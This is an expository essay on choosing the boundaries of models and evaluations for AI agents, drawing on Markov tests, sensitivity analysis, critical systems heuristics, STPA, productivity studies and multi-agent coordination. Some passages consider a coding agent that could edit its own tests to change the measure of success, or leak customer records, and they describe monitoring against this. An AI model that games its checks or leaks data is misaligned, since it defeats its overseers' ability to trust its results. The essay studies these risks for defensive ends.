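Influence diagrams also provide a rule about what to leave out. A modeller can replace an outside cause with chance if it affects only one thing in the diagram, but has to draw it if it affects several. This is because Everitt and colleagues assume that the factors a model omits, which they confusingly call "exogenous", are independent of one another. Suppose the registry is unavailable for 10 per cent of runs, and that this prevents the agent from both installing a package and running the test suite. A model that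 omits the registry and treats the two failures as independent will predict that they occur together in 1 per cent of runs, when they actually do so in 10 per cent.

### Signs that something is missing

A modeller may be able to tell from the records of a run that the state is incomplete, even if nobody knows what is missing. To check for the Markov property, the modeller can predict what comes next from the present state and action, first without the history and then with it. If the history improves the predictions, the state may lack something relevant.

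Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, turned this idea into a statistical test and tried it on a game in which a tiger is hiding behind one of two doors. The player can listen, but hears the tiger at the correct door only 70 per cent of the time. Suppose we take the latest noise as the state, and it came from the left. The chance that the next noise will also come from the left is

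0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

If the noise before it also came from the left, the tiger is more likely to be on the left, and the chance rises to about 0.64. The state and the action (listening) are the same in both cases, but the prediction depends on the history because the state doesn't include the tiger.

In most of the settings Shi and colleagues simulated, the test detected this problem in well over half of the simulations. When they added the tiger's true position to the state, the test raised false alarms only about as often as it should. Adding more noises to the state would not have solved the problem completely, because each further noise gives a little more information about where the tiger is.

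A longer history is sometimes enough. Shi and colleagues also examined eight weeks of data on six people with type 1 diabetes. Each hour's record contained blood sugar, carbohydrates eaten and exercise, and the action was a dose of insulin. They built states from one hour of records, then two, and so on, until the test no longer rejected the Markov property. The p-values, which measure how surprising the data would be if the property held, were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. They stopped at four hours because their threshold was 0.01, but a threshold of 0.1 would have kept them going. Learning from four hours of records also produced the policy with the best estimated value, −52.57, compared with −90.82 for one hour. Eight hours gave −54.85, which is too close to tell which is better from only six patients.

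The check has several weaknesses. A faulty sensor or a gradual change in the surroundings can make history useful even when the modeller has thought of every relevant element. A short record may not contain enough evidence to reject anything. Shi and colleagues also assume that a fixed policy chose the actions from the present state alone. A coding agent that consults last week's notes can satisfy this assumption only if the notes are part of the state.

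### Whether the answer would change

A model, like one of Savage's small worlds, can safely omit anything that would not change the conclusion. Sensitivity analysis tests this by varying an element over a plausible range and checking whether the conclusion changes.

Suppose a delivery robot succeeds with probability 0.9 in a clear aisle and 0.3 in a busy one. In a laboratory where 90 per cent of aisles are clear, its success rate is

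0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

In a warehouse where only 40 per cent are clear, it is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54.

The laboratory's figure is correct for the laboratory. The engineers make a mistake only if they leave crowding out of their description and expect the same robot to do as well in the warehouse. The robot's success rate is 0.3 + 0.6c, where c is the share of aisles that are clear. A buyer who requires a success rate of at least 0.7 should therefore want this robot only where at least two thirds of the aisles are clear.

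Whether crowding matters to a comparison depends on the competitors.

| Robot | Clear aisle | Busy aisle | Laboratory | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

The first robot beats the third by 0.1 however crowded the aisles are, so a buyer choosing between these two can ignore crowding. But the second robot is better than the first when fewer than 75 per cent of aisles are clear, and a buyer who relied on the laboratory results would choose the wrong one for the warehouse.

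Research on state abstraction, which merges detailed states into simpler ones, uses the same idea. *MetaDecomp* (2026), which concerns choosing among stored methods for a task, explains that extra detail can't raise the lowest achievable expected loss, because an ideal chooser could ignore it. The detail lowers that loss only if it would sometimes change the best choice. Suppose the warehouse can send a different robot to each aisle. If it can't tell clear aisles from busy ones, it does best by sending the second robot every time, which succeeds 68 per cent of the time. If it can tell them apart, sending the first robot to clear aisles and the second to busy ones raises the success rate to 72 per cent. The same information wouldn't help if the warehouse had only the first and third robots, because it wouldn't change the best choice.

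Real choosers aren't ideal, so this doesn't justify including everything. *MetaDecomp* notes that finer states can make it harder to find an exact match in past experience. A company with records of 1,000 repairs and ten kinds of fault has an average of 100 examples of each. If it also distinguishes twenty versions of a package, it has an average of five examples for each combination of fault and version.

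An abstraction that is harmless in one place can also be harmful in another. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the value an agent loses when it trains on simplified states and is then tested from different starting conditions. The bound depends on which states the simplified policy and the best policy visit from the test's starting conditions, so a simplification that works in training may not work in the test. An agent that treats clear and busy aisles as the same state loses little in a laboratory where the aisles are nearly always clear, but it loses more in the warehouse.

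Sensitivity analysis can fail if engineers vary only one thing at a time. Suppose a coding agent can leak customer records only if it has both a network connection and permission to read the records. If the engineers test the connection without the permission, then the permission without the connection, they will find no leak either time and might conclude that neither matters. Twenty elements make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all, so the engineers need some knowledge of how the elements work to choose which combinations to test.

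### What the records cannot show

If the robot's laboratory has no busy aisles, the engineers can run 10,000 trials and measure precisely that the robot succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, yet have no evidence that crowding is a problem. The Markov check won't help, because an element that never varies leaves no pattern in the history. More trials of the same kind would make the engineers more confident in the 90 per cent figure without revealing the problem.

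The same difficulty arises when an agent affects something that never affects it in return. Suppose two companies have coding agents that upload packages to a public registry. Nobody uses the first company's packages, while the second company's packages break the programs of strangers who install them. If the strangers don't complain, the two companies may have identical records. Any calculation that uses only those records must then give the same answer for both, so no statistical test of the records could show which company is causing harm.

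The only remedy is information from outside the boundary. The engineers can inspect the network settings, ask warehouse staff how busy they get, change something deliberately, or contact people who might have installed the package. These methods work better than collecting another month of records, but each requires someone to have an idea of where to look.

### A procedure for the coding agent

Suppose the company must decide whether to let the agent repair billing faults unsupervised. It wants at least 80 per cent of repairs to succeed and no customer records to leave its machines. The engineers could proceed as follows.

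1. Write down the decision and the results that would change it. The company has two requirements here, and each needs its own boundary, since the accountant's log matters only to the second.

2. List the elements and trace their connections. The nine candidates from the harness to the internet are a good start. The engineers should then check every permission, network route and scheduled job on the machine itself, since past runs show only the routes that the agent happened to use. An element stays on the list if nobody can check its connections.

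3. Ask whether the agent can change each element, and whether the element can change the answer. The price of electricity fails on both counts, so the engineers can drop it. The agent can't change the bank's exchange rates, but they affect what customers pay, so they stay in as inputs. The registry needs arrows in both directions if the agent has permission to upload.

4. Draw the paths from the agent's edits to the verdict, and from its edits to anything else the company wants to protect. The engineers can close a dangerous path, for example by making the test files read-only, or leave it open and monitor it.

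5. Look for missing state. Because the coding agent's state is too large for a test built for a few measurements, the engineers can save a copy of everything their model includes and restore it on two machines with different histories. If the agent succeeds in 90 per cent of runs on a newly started machine but only 60 per cent on one that has been busy all week, something outside the copy is affecting it, perhaps a background job.

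6. Vary the remaining elements over the range the company expects, along with any pairs that might work in combination. Suppose the agent makes 45 successful repairs out of 50 with a frozen registry and 44 with a live one. That difference could easily be chance and wouldn't affect the decision about repairs. If it succeeds only 35 times when a colleague is editing the same files, its rate is 70 per cent, which is below the company's requirement, and colleagues have to stay in the model.

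7. Stop when nothing left on the list could plausibly reverse the decision, or when another test would cost more than it could save. If the engineers see a 2 per cent chance of an overlooked problem that would cost $50,000, the expected loss is $1,000, and a $400 test that would reliably find it is worth running. At 0.2 per cent, the expected loss is $100 and the test isn't worthwhile. These percentages are guesses. For a leak of customer records, which nobody can undo, it is safer to disconnect the network than to rely on them.

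8. Redraw the boundary when one of the facts behind it changes. A new package, permission or harness sends the engineers back to step 2, and a new question sends them back to step 1. Colleagues who change their habits because of the agent can alter the results of step 6 while the list stays the same. The engineers should also go back if they see something their diagram can't explain, such as a change to a file that neither the agent nor anyone on the list has touched.

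## How do the purpose and the people affected decide the boundary?

The engineers' procedure starts from one decision about whether to let the agent repair billing faults unsupervised. But a manager buying licences wants to know how much work the agent will do, and a customer wants to know whether her next bill will be right. The customer may learn nothing from a model whose boundary suits the manager. Economists have measured how much the answers can differ.

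### One set of tools, several productivity figures

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared their later output. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work alone and return a finished change. The table gives the increase at each stage of production about five to seven months after adoption.

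| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none reported | 30% |

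Demirer and colleagues found that AI raised coding activity, measured in commits, by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. This comparison slightly overstates the gap because only the commits figure includes autonomous agents. Without them, commits rose by about 145 per cent. The releases figure also covers fewer people, since the researchers had to drop every developer who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption. The gap is still too large for these details to explain.

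The figure for commits has a narrow boundary that includes the developer, her tools and her code. It is the right one for a manager who wants to know how many more changes reviewers will have to read. The figure for releases also depends on those reviewers and on whoever merges, tests and publishes the code, so it is more useful to a company that hopes to ship products sooner.

A third boundary includes the public. Demirer and colleagues could not track the developers they studied into the app stores, so they counted all new apps there each month, except those from the largest technology companies. Apple's store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 apps a month until early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, stayed about the same. The share of new apps with fewer than ten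 ratings rose from 79 to 86 per cent. Downloads of new apps didn't rise on Google's store either.

*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood's summary for MIT's business school, presents the extra apps as an effect of AI adoption. The evidence for this is weaker than for commits, because the app store data has no matched group of developers without the tools. Demirer and colleagues also can't tell whether the new apps are worse or whether people have no more attention to give. Each time they widened the boundary, they measured something closer to what the public cares about but had weaker evidence of its cause.

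They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If that output grows by a factor A while people do no more than they did, the next stage grows by a factor of

G = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 per cent, so A is 3.28 and G is about 1.54. The model therefore predicts 54 per cent more files, and the measured increase was 51 per cent. Applying the formula to each later stage, with the previous result as input, predicts 9 per cent more releases at the last stage, and the measured increase was 10 per cent. This close match is partly expected, because Demirer and colleagues chose the model's two parameters to fit these same gains. They also call the model highly stylized. However large A becomes, G can't exceed 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, so even unlimited code would raise the next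 stage's output by at most 59 per cent. A narrow boundary around the developer and her code leaves out the people who set this limit.

None of these figures would help the customer whose card the billing program charged twice. The study doesn't cover companies' internal software, and a perfect repair might add one commit but no new apps or downloads.

### Whose purpose counts

Cilliers' argument that purpose frames a description leaves open whose purpose it should be. The philosopher and systems scientist C. West Churchman advised planners to "sweep in" more than they were inclined to. Jose (2024), in *Cybernetics of the Systems Approach*, describes sweeping-in as expanding the boundaries of an inquiry, and notes that Churchman credited the idea to his teacher, E. A. Singer. Churchman also thought a systems approach begins with seeing the world through another person's eyes. For the billing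 repair, this would mean including the support staff who take the complaints as well as more of the software.

The advice doesn't say what to sweep in first. Werner Ulrich, who built on Churchman's work, turned it into a list of questions. Ulrich, in *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)*, starts from the boundary judgement, a decision about which facts, people and values an analysis treats as relevant. Every proposal contains such judgements, whether or not its authors notice them, and every proposal is partial in two senses, because it considers only part of the situation and serves some people better than others. Boundary critique is the practice of bringing these judgements into the open and comparing them with alternatives. It uses twelve questions in four groups, which Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, arrange roughly like this:

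| Source of | People | Their concern | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who benefits? | What is the purpose? | What counts as an improvement? |
| Control | Who decides? | Which conditions of success do they control? | Which conditions do they not control? |
| Knowledge | Who counts as an expert? | Which skills and knowledge matter? | What is supposed to guarantee success? |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people affected but not involved? | What chance do those people have to reject the plan's assumptions? | What room is there to reconcile different views of improvement? |

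Ulrich recommends asking each question twice, once about how things are and once about how they ought to be. A difference between the answers suggests that people haven't settled the boundary. One question from each group is enough to show this for the coding agent.

*What counts as an improvement?* At present, a repair counts as an improvement if the test suite passes. The standard ought to be that customers pay once and those who paid twice get their money back. That would bring refunds inside the outer limit, and the department responsible for them may not know the agent exists.

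Ulrich defines the decision-maker as whoever can change the measure of improvement. Officially, this is the engineering manager. But if the agent can edit the tests, it can also change the measure, and presumably nobody meant to give it that power.

*Which knowledge matters?* The engineers consult other programmers, but support staff may know that the double charges mostly affect people who press "pay" again when the page is slow. With that information, the engineers would know where to look and what to test.

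Probably nobody speaks for the people who are affected but not involved. The company could ask a customer representative to read the test plan. If the agent can upload packages, the company should also think about the strangers who might install them.

People don't need to be programmers to answer these questions. Ulrich holds that experts and lay people are equals in making boundary judgements, since someone can be an expert in billing software without knowing whose losses should count. His example is a plan to introduce a new crop in a poor region of Guyana. A farmer can ask who will have the means and skills to grow the crop without disputing the agronomists' forecasts. If only the better-off will, the planners have to defend a choice they may not have known they were making. Similarly, a customer can ask who checks that she gets her refund.

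Ulrich denies that any method can identify the right boundary. *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (i2Insights, 2022) calls the choice "a question of legitimacy rather than of validity", which he would leave to democratic decision-making once everyone can see what each proposal leaves out. This seems right for deciding whose losses matter, but too strong for deciding what can cause them. A company's staff might vote unanimously to leave the network out of their model, and the agent could still send a customer's address over it. Ulrich himself says that facts, values and boundary judgements depend on one another, so a new fact about the network should be enough to reopen the vote.

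### People at the margin

When two groups draw different boundaries, some people fall inside the wider one but outside the narrower. *Systemic Intervention* (Midgley, 2000) examines what happens to them. Gerald Midgley had proposed in the early 1990s that such people tend to become strongly valued or devalued, which he called "sacred" or "profane". If the group in charge looks down on them, the narrow boundary seems natural and their concerns go unnoticed. If it esteems them, the wider boundary prevails. Habits and ceremonies then keep the arrangement in place.

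The people who review the coding agent's changes are in this position. An engineer can leave them out when counting commits but not when counting releases. Demirer and colleagues describe human work at the later stages as a bottleneck, which is accurate if the aim is more releases. For a customer, the same reviewer might notice that a repair charges her a third time. A company that thinks of reviewers only as a bottleneck will look for ways to reduce reviewing, and may hold a weekly meeting where reviewers voice their worries and nothing changes. Midgley's theory gives the company a reason to check whether it left reviewers out because they don't matter to the question or because they are a nuisance, though it doesn't establish that the reviewers are right.

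### A fair score in an unfair court

Leaving people out can also invalidate a mathematical guarantee. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) calls one version of this mistake the framing trap, which means failing to model the whole system in which a social standard such as fairness is meant to hold. Its main example is software that estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. A judge sees the score and then releases the defendant, sets bail or orders detention.

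A developer can study the score alone and promise that certain thresholds will keep racial disparity below some limit. But the score is only a recommendation, and judges don't follow it consistently. Suppose the software recommends detaining 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two racial groups, so its own disparity is zero. A judge accepts every recommendation to detain, but overrules 10 per cent of the recommendations to release in the first group and 30 per cent in the second. She then detains 30 + 7 = 37 of every 100 defendants in the first group and 30 + 21 = 51 in the second, a disparity of 14 percentage points.

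The developer's calculation is correct for the score, and it may be what a court needs to compare two products. But a defendant wants to know whether the court will treat her fairly, and to answer that, the model has to include the judge.

Selbst and colleagues suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social element, and telling people which parts the guarantee covers. They don't recommend including everyone, because that would lose the benefits of simplifying. The minimum is modest, and they don't specify which social element matters most. A model that includes the judge but not the police will miss any bias in who gets arrested. They also argue from examples and don't test whether models with a social element predict better. Their advice to state what a guarantee covers doesn't depend on such a test, because a court that knows the guarantee covers only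 the score can examine its judges separately.

They also warn that designers who start with the technology and gradually add more of its surroundings never reach a point where they ask whether to build it. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) apply this line of criticism to the debate on systemic risk from AI, and want policymakers and designers to look at the political conditions that shape a design.

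### Starting from the losses

Safety engineers can avoid starting with the technology by using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it for aircraft, power plants and other systems in which accidents often come from interactions between parts that all work as specified. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, describes the method's four steps.

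1. Name the losses that stakeholders refuse to accept, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that produces a loss when conditions outside are at their worst.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
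4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

Analysts set the system's boundary in the first step. Leveson and Thomas advise them to include the parts over which the designers have some control. Everything else belongs to the environment, but the analysis still accounts for it, because the definition of a hazard includes worst-case conditions in the environment.

For the coding agent, one loss is customers paying money they don't owe. The hazard is a live billing program that can send the same charge twice. The company controls the harness, the permissions, the tests, the reviewers and the timing of releases, so these are inside the boundary. The bank's network is outside it. In bad conditions, the network may process a payment but lose the confirmation, so the billing program treats the payment as failed and sends it again. The company can't stop the network from failing, but it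 can give each payment a unique number so the bank recognizes a repeat. An engineer whose tests simulate a bank that always replies probably wouldn't think to add this number.

The third step also reveals problems that a test suite may miss. A correct repair is still unsafe if the agent releases it during the nightly billing run, when half the customers have paid under the old rules. It is also unsafe to rely on a reviewer's approval if she saw the new code but not the agent's changes to the tests.

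This approach and the formal tests of relevance can give different results for the same element. The bank's exchange rates stay in a predictive model as inputs, but STPA puts them outside the boundary because the company can't set them. The difference is harmless as long as nobody takes "outside the system" to mean "irrelevant".

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might leak sensitive information. He started from a safety argument other researchers had published, listed the unsafe commands, and traced how some of them could arise. He concluded that it can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and recommended it as a check on existing safety measures rather than a replacement. Since the agent was hypothetical, the exercise can't show how often those extra causes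 would lead to a real leak.

STPA still relies on the kind of judgements Ulrich wanted to expose, because somebody has to decide who counts as a stakeholder before anyone can list the losses. Control is also partly a matter of choice. A company might say that the package registry is beyond its control, although it could keep its own inspected copies of the packages at modest cost. Ulrich asks what the decision-maker *ought* to control, which is a useful check on that excuse.

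### Where sweeping in stops

Critics can fairly object that sweeping in has no end. The repair affects customers, who bank with firms that lend to other firms, so a model of a billing fault could keep growing until it included the whole economy. Every addition takes time, and some make the answer vaguer, as happened when Demirer and colleagues moved from commits to app stores.

Midgley accepts that nobody can include everything. He thinks an analyst understands more by exploring several boundaries than by taking one for granted, however wide it is. Three boundaries can be enough to show whether a conclusion depends on the choice. If the agent looks worth having whether the company counts passed tests, correct bills or complaints, the company can stop there. If counting complaints changes the answer, the company knows it needs to debate that boundary.

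STPA gives a different reason to stop, since a company gains little from a detailed model of something it can neither influence nor guard against. A narrow boundary also does less harm when people know about it. Ulrich thinks that people who hide their boundary judgements claim too much, so an engineer does nothing wrong by leaving out the customers if she reports that the agent "passes our tests on a disconnected machine", but she would claim too much if she reported that it "fixes billing faults".

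### Choosing a flattering boundary

If boundaries depend on purpose, an evaluator can pick the purpose that makes the result look best. From the same GitHub figures, a vendor could truthfully advertise 17 times as much code, and a rival could truthfully reply that releases had grown by less than a third.

Chance makes this worse. Suppose a tool has no effect at all, and the vendor measures it with six different boundaries, each of which has a 5 per cent chance of showing an apparent benefit by luck. If the six results are independent, the chance that at least one looks good is

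1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26.

Measures of the same work usually rise and fall together, so the true chance is probably lower, but it is still more than the 5 per cent a reader would assume from the one good result.

Once the question is fixed, a boundary can be wrong for it. Suppose the agent attempts 100 repairs, of which 90 pass the tests and 72 stop the double charges. A company that asks whether customers will stop paying twice has to use the 72, regardless of who would prefer the 90.

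The other part is to state the boundary before seeing any results. Medical researchers often register the main outcome of a trial before it begins, so that they can't switch to whichever outcome improved. The company could do the same in a short dated statement:

- The question is whether the agent's repairs stop double charges.
- The agent is the model together with its harness.
- The outer limit takes in the billing program, the reviewers, the bank's replies and customers' statements for 30 days after each release.
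- A repair succeeds if no customer pays twice for the same purchase in that time.

The agent's score under this statement is 72 per cent. The company may also publish the 90 per cent figure, labelled as the share of repairs that passed the tests.

Stating the boundary in advance doesn't stop someone from choosing a flattering one. A vendor that knows its agent is good at passing tests can declare that only tests will count. So it also matters who reads the statement while it can still change. If the support staff and a customer representative read it first, they can ask about refunds before the company has a score to defend.

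In an open system, a declared boundary may also turn out to be wrong during the run. If a second coding agent starts editing the same files in the third week, the engineers should keep the score they planned, add another that accounts for the second agent, and disclose that they added it later. If customer records leak by a route outside the declared boundary, the engineers still have to investigate. Declaring a boundary commits them to a way of calculating the score, but they remain responsible for whatever else the agent does.

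## What if the environment contains others who respond to the agent?

The company's declared boundary includes the reviewers who check the coding agent's repairs. Unlike the bank's exchange rates, a reviewer may change her behavior in response to the agent. If its first fifty repairs are sound, she may read the fifty-first less carefully. Other programs can change too, for instance when a second coding agent learns from the first one's edits. An engineer can still treat these people and programs as part of the environment, but her description of them may become false while the agent is working.

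### Averaging over a partner

The usual way to fold another agent into the environment is to average over what it might do. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, gives the formulas. Let a be the agent's action, b the other agent's (the "peer's") action, and πₑ(b | s) the probability that the peer chooses b in state s during episode e. From the agent's point of view, the environment is then

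Pₑ(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) × πₑ(b | s)

Rₑ(s, a) = Σ R(s, a, b) × πₑ(b | s),

where both sums run over the peer's possible actions. Pₑ gives the chances of each next state and Rₑ gives the expected reward. Neither formula mentions b on the left, so the peer has disappeared into the surroundings. If the agent can pass a gate only while the peer holds a switch, and the peer holds it 80 per cent of the time, the agent simply faces a gate that sticks one time in five.

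Suppose the agent and the peer each go left or right, and the agent earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the peer goes left with probability 0.8, going left is worth 0.8 to the agent and going right is worth 0.2. If the peer later goes left with probability 0.3, left is worth 0.3 and right is worth 0.7. The better choice is now right, although the rules haven't changed. An engineer who pools equal numbers of old and new episodes will estimate that left is worth 0.55 and wrongly recommend it.

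Averaging also requires the peer's policy to depend only on the state and to stay fixed within an episode. Suppose instead that the peer copies the agent's previous move. An agent that chooses at random will match it half the time, so both actions will appear from its records to be worth 0.5. But an agent that always goes left will match it every time after the first move. The engineer can repair the model by adding the agent's last move to the state. Malenfant likewise requires the state to include any memory the peer carries, and warns that the agent may not be able to observe all of this larger state.

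*ALSO* (2026) uses the same average for language-model agents in simulated conversations. The agent sees only the reward it gets, not the expected reward, which shifts as the other speakers change their policies.

### How long learned habits last

An agent that has learned a task usually relies on steps that worked before. In a game with a locked door, every successful run might include finding the key, reaching the door and opening it. Malenfant uses the term "core" for the longest sequences that all successful runs of a task share. If a peer learns to fetch the key, the agent can succeed without finding it, and that step drops out of the core.

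A strict definition makes the core very fragile, since a single kind of exception is enough to remove a step. Malenfant therefore measures coverage, the share of successful runs that contain a given sequence, and proves that coverage can fall only gradually if the peer changes gradually. Suppose that a fraction p₀ of runs succeed at first, that an episode has n moves, and that the peer's probabilities shift by at most d from one episode to the next. If coverage starts m above the level the engineers will accept, it stays acceptable for at least

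m × p₀ / (d × n)

episodes, rounded down. With p₀ = 0.8, n = 10, d = 0.001 and a fall from 100 to 90 per cent allowed, the guarantee lasts for 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.001 × 10) = 8 episodes. If the peer changes half as fast, it lasts for 16. The sequence may survive much longer, because the guarantee covers the worst case and the peer may stop changing. Malenfant proves that the lifetime also has an upper limit in proportion to 1/(learning rate), but only if the peer keeps moving in a direction that erodes the sequence.

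Malenfant tested this in a simulated corridor with two routes to a goal. The top route works only if the peer holds a switch and leaves a rock in place, and the bottom one only if the peer clears the rock. At first, the peer always held the switch, so every successful run used the top route. When the peer had a 0.0002 chance of clearing the rock at each move, some successful runs did not use the top route. A tolerance of 10 per cent kept the route in the core until that chance reached about 0.013. When the peer learned by itself, the route stayed above the chosen level for an average of 128 updates at a learning rate of 0.25, 65 at 0.5 and 33 at 1. These results agree closely with the theory, but the corridor has only 12 states and Malenfant designed it to have the features the theory describes.

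A step may become unreliable even if every successful run includes it. In another corridor test, the peer held the switch less and less often but never cleared the rock. The chance that a fixed plan for taking the top route would succeed fell from 100 to about 10 per cent. An engineer who looked only at successful runs would not notice the drop, because all of them still used that route.

Malenfant also tested whether falling coverage can warn of failure before it happens, and the evidence is mixed. His measure scored higher than the alternative in two experiments whose methods and analysis he fixed before the final runs. In one, a controller's machinery gradually weakened. Average precision, which is 1 when a warning signal ranks every coming failure above every false alarm, was 0.592 for his measure and 0.355 for a falling trend in reward. In the other, a program that recognized handwritten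 digits learned to rely on misleading marks, and the scores were closer, at 0.384 and 0.345. Neither experiment included a peer. The changes came from outside, and in the first experiment his monitor also used information about the machinery that was not used in the reward trend.

In the experiment with learning partners, Malenfant's planned measure, the level of coverage, scored 0.526, well below the 0.743 of the reward trend, so the planned test failed. After examining the results, he replaced that measure with the recent fall in coverage, which scored 0.971 on the same eight pairs of agents. This exploratory result is a good reason to repeat the experiment with new pairs, but until somebody does, the claim that lost coverage predicts failures caused by learning partners is a hypothesis.

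### Language models and unfamiliar partners

Language-model agents can run into this problem even when their partner doesn't learn, since a partner from another company may already behave differently. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small cooperative game. Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which. Both gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing anything, or give up 5 to remove the wall. Either player can also stop for a small reward.

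If both players already agree that "on" means cat, the light earns them 10. They have no chance to agree, however. If p is the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intended, and he always guesses, signalling is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

while removing the wall is worth a certain 5. Alice should therefore use the light only if p is more than 0.75. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat and coordinated well with copies of itself. In one game GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning was dog. An evaluator who tested Gemini only with Gemini would have rated it an excellent partner.

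Having the same model on both sides doesn't guarantee a shared convention either. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 per cent of cases as Alice, but in only about 5 per cent when Hayler and colleagues told it that Bob was an identical copy. It then switched on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob couldn't learn anything from the light. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the safe strategy in the original game. Newer models showed no clear trend. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. When all the agents were given the same general advice about coordination, they consistently chose the safe 5, though independent developers would first have to agree on the advice.

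Partners can also change during a task. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, studied this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A language model may correctly infer that its partner has started fetching plates, yet carry on fetching plates itself. Their agent keeps a probability for each job the partner might be doing. Suppose it gives 0.8 to chopping and 0.2 to washing up, and the partner walks to the sink, which a chopper would do 10 per cent of the time and a washer 90 per cent. The probability of washing up rises to

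0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

The agent checks whether the move contradicts its old estimate before updating it, and replans only if the contradiction is strong enough. Simpler agents that replanned at fixed times or after certain events could earn similar rewards, but only by replanning more than 100 times per episode, roughly a hundred times as often as this agent. Comparing rewards alone would have missed this difference.

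Comparisons with people suggest that language models adjust unevenly. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), people's cooperation rate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma rose from 27.4 to 37.6 per cent when another round became more likely, while the models' rate barely changed, from 38.4 to 37.8 per cent. But in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens of Game Theory* (2025), the best model adapted faster than people to an opponent that switched strategy once, while people cooperated more after the switch. Only ten people took part, so this comparison is weak. Programs trained specifically for coordination can recover quickly. *CooT* (2025) reports that recovery took an average of 3.67 episodes after a sudden change of partner in Overcooked. An evaluation that ended after two episodes would have missed most of that recovery.

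### Predictions that change what they predict

People may react to a system even if it only publishes a number. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

Suppose a bank predicts that θ per cent of a group of customers will default, sets its interest rates accordingly, and finds that the actual figure is

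10 + 0.5θ

per cent. If the bank starts by predicting 0, it will observe 10 and correct its prediction to 10. Higher interest then raises defaults to 15 per cent, so the bank corrects the prediction again. Successive corrections run 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, and approach 20. At 20 the prediction comes true, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable.

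They prove that retraining reaches a unique stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how strongly outcomes respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and β limits how sharply its slope can change. For squared error γ/β is 1, and in the bank's case ε is 0.5, so the gap to 20 halves at each step. Stronger or more abrupt reactions can keep the predictions from settling. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 0.5 and 1 if it is lower, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic app could similarly alternate between roads if each day it sent every driver to the road that was empty the day before.

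A stable prediction may not have the lowest error. Count a default as 1 and a repaid loan as 0. When the bank predicts 20 per cent, its average squared error is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. When it predicts 0, only 10 per cent default, and the error is 0.1 × 1² = 0.1. The false prediction has the lower error because it makes repayment easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable prediction and the one with the lowest error must be close together when outcomes respond only weakly to the model, but here the response is too strong for that.

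An auditor who compares the bank's predicted default rate of 20 per cent with the actual rate of 20 per cent will find the prediction accurate. She will not learn that the default rate would have been 10 per cent if the bank had charged everybody its ordinary interest rate. To find that out, she needs to know what happens under a different prediction, which she can't learn from the bank's current records.

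*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) examines cases in which the model has a large influence on outcomes. It proves that retraining can still settle down if outcomes also contain a small factor that doesn't depend on the model and if training suitably restrains the size of the predictions. Settling down is useful, but it doesn't establish that the predictions do any good, as the bank example shows.

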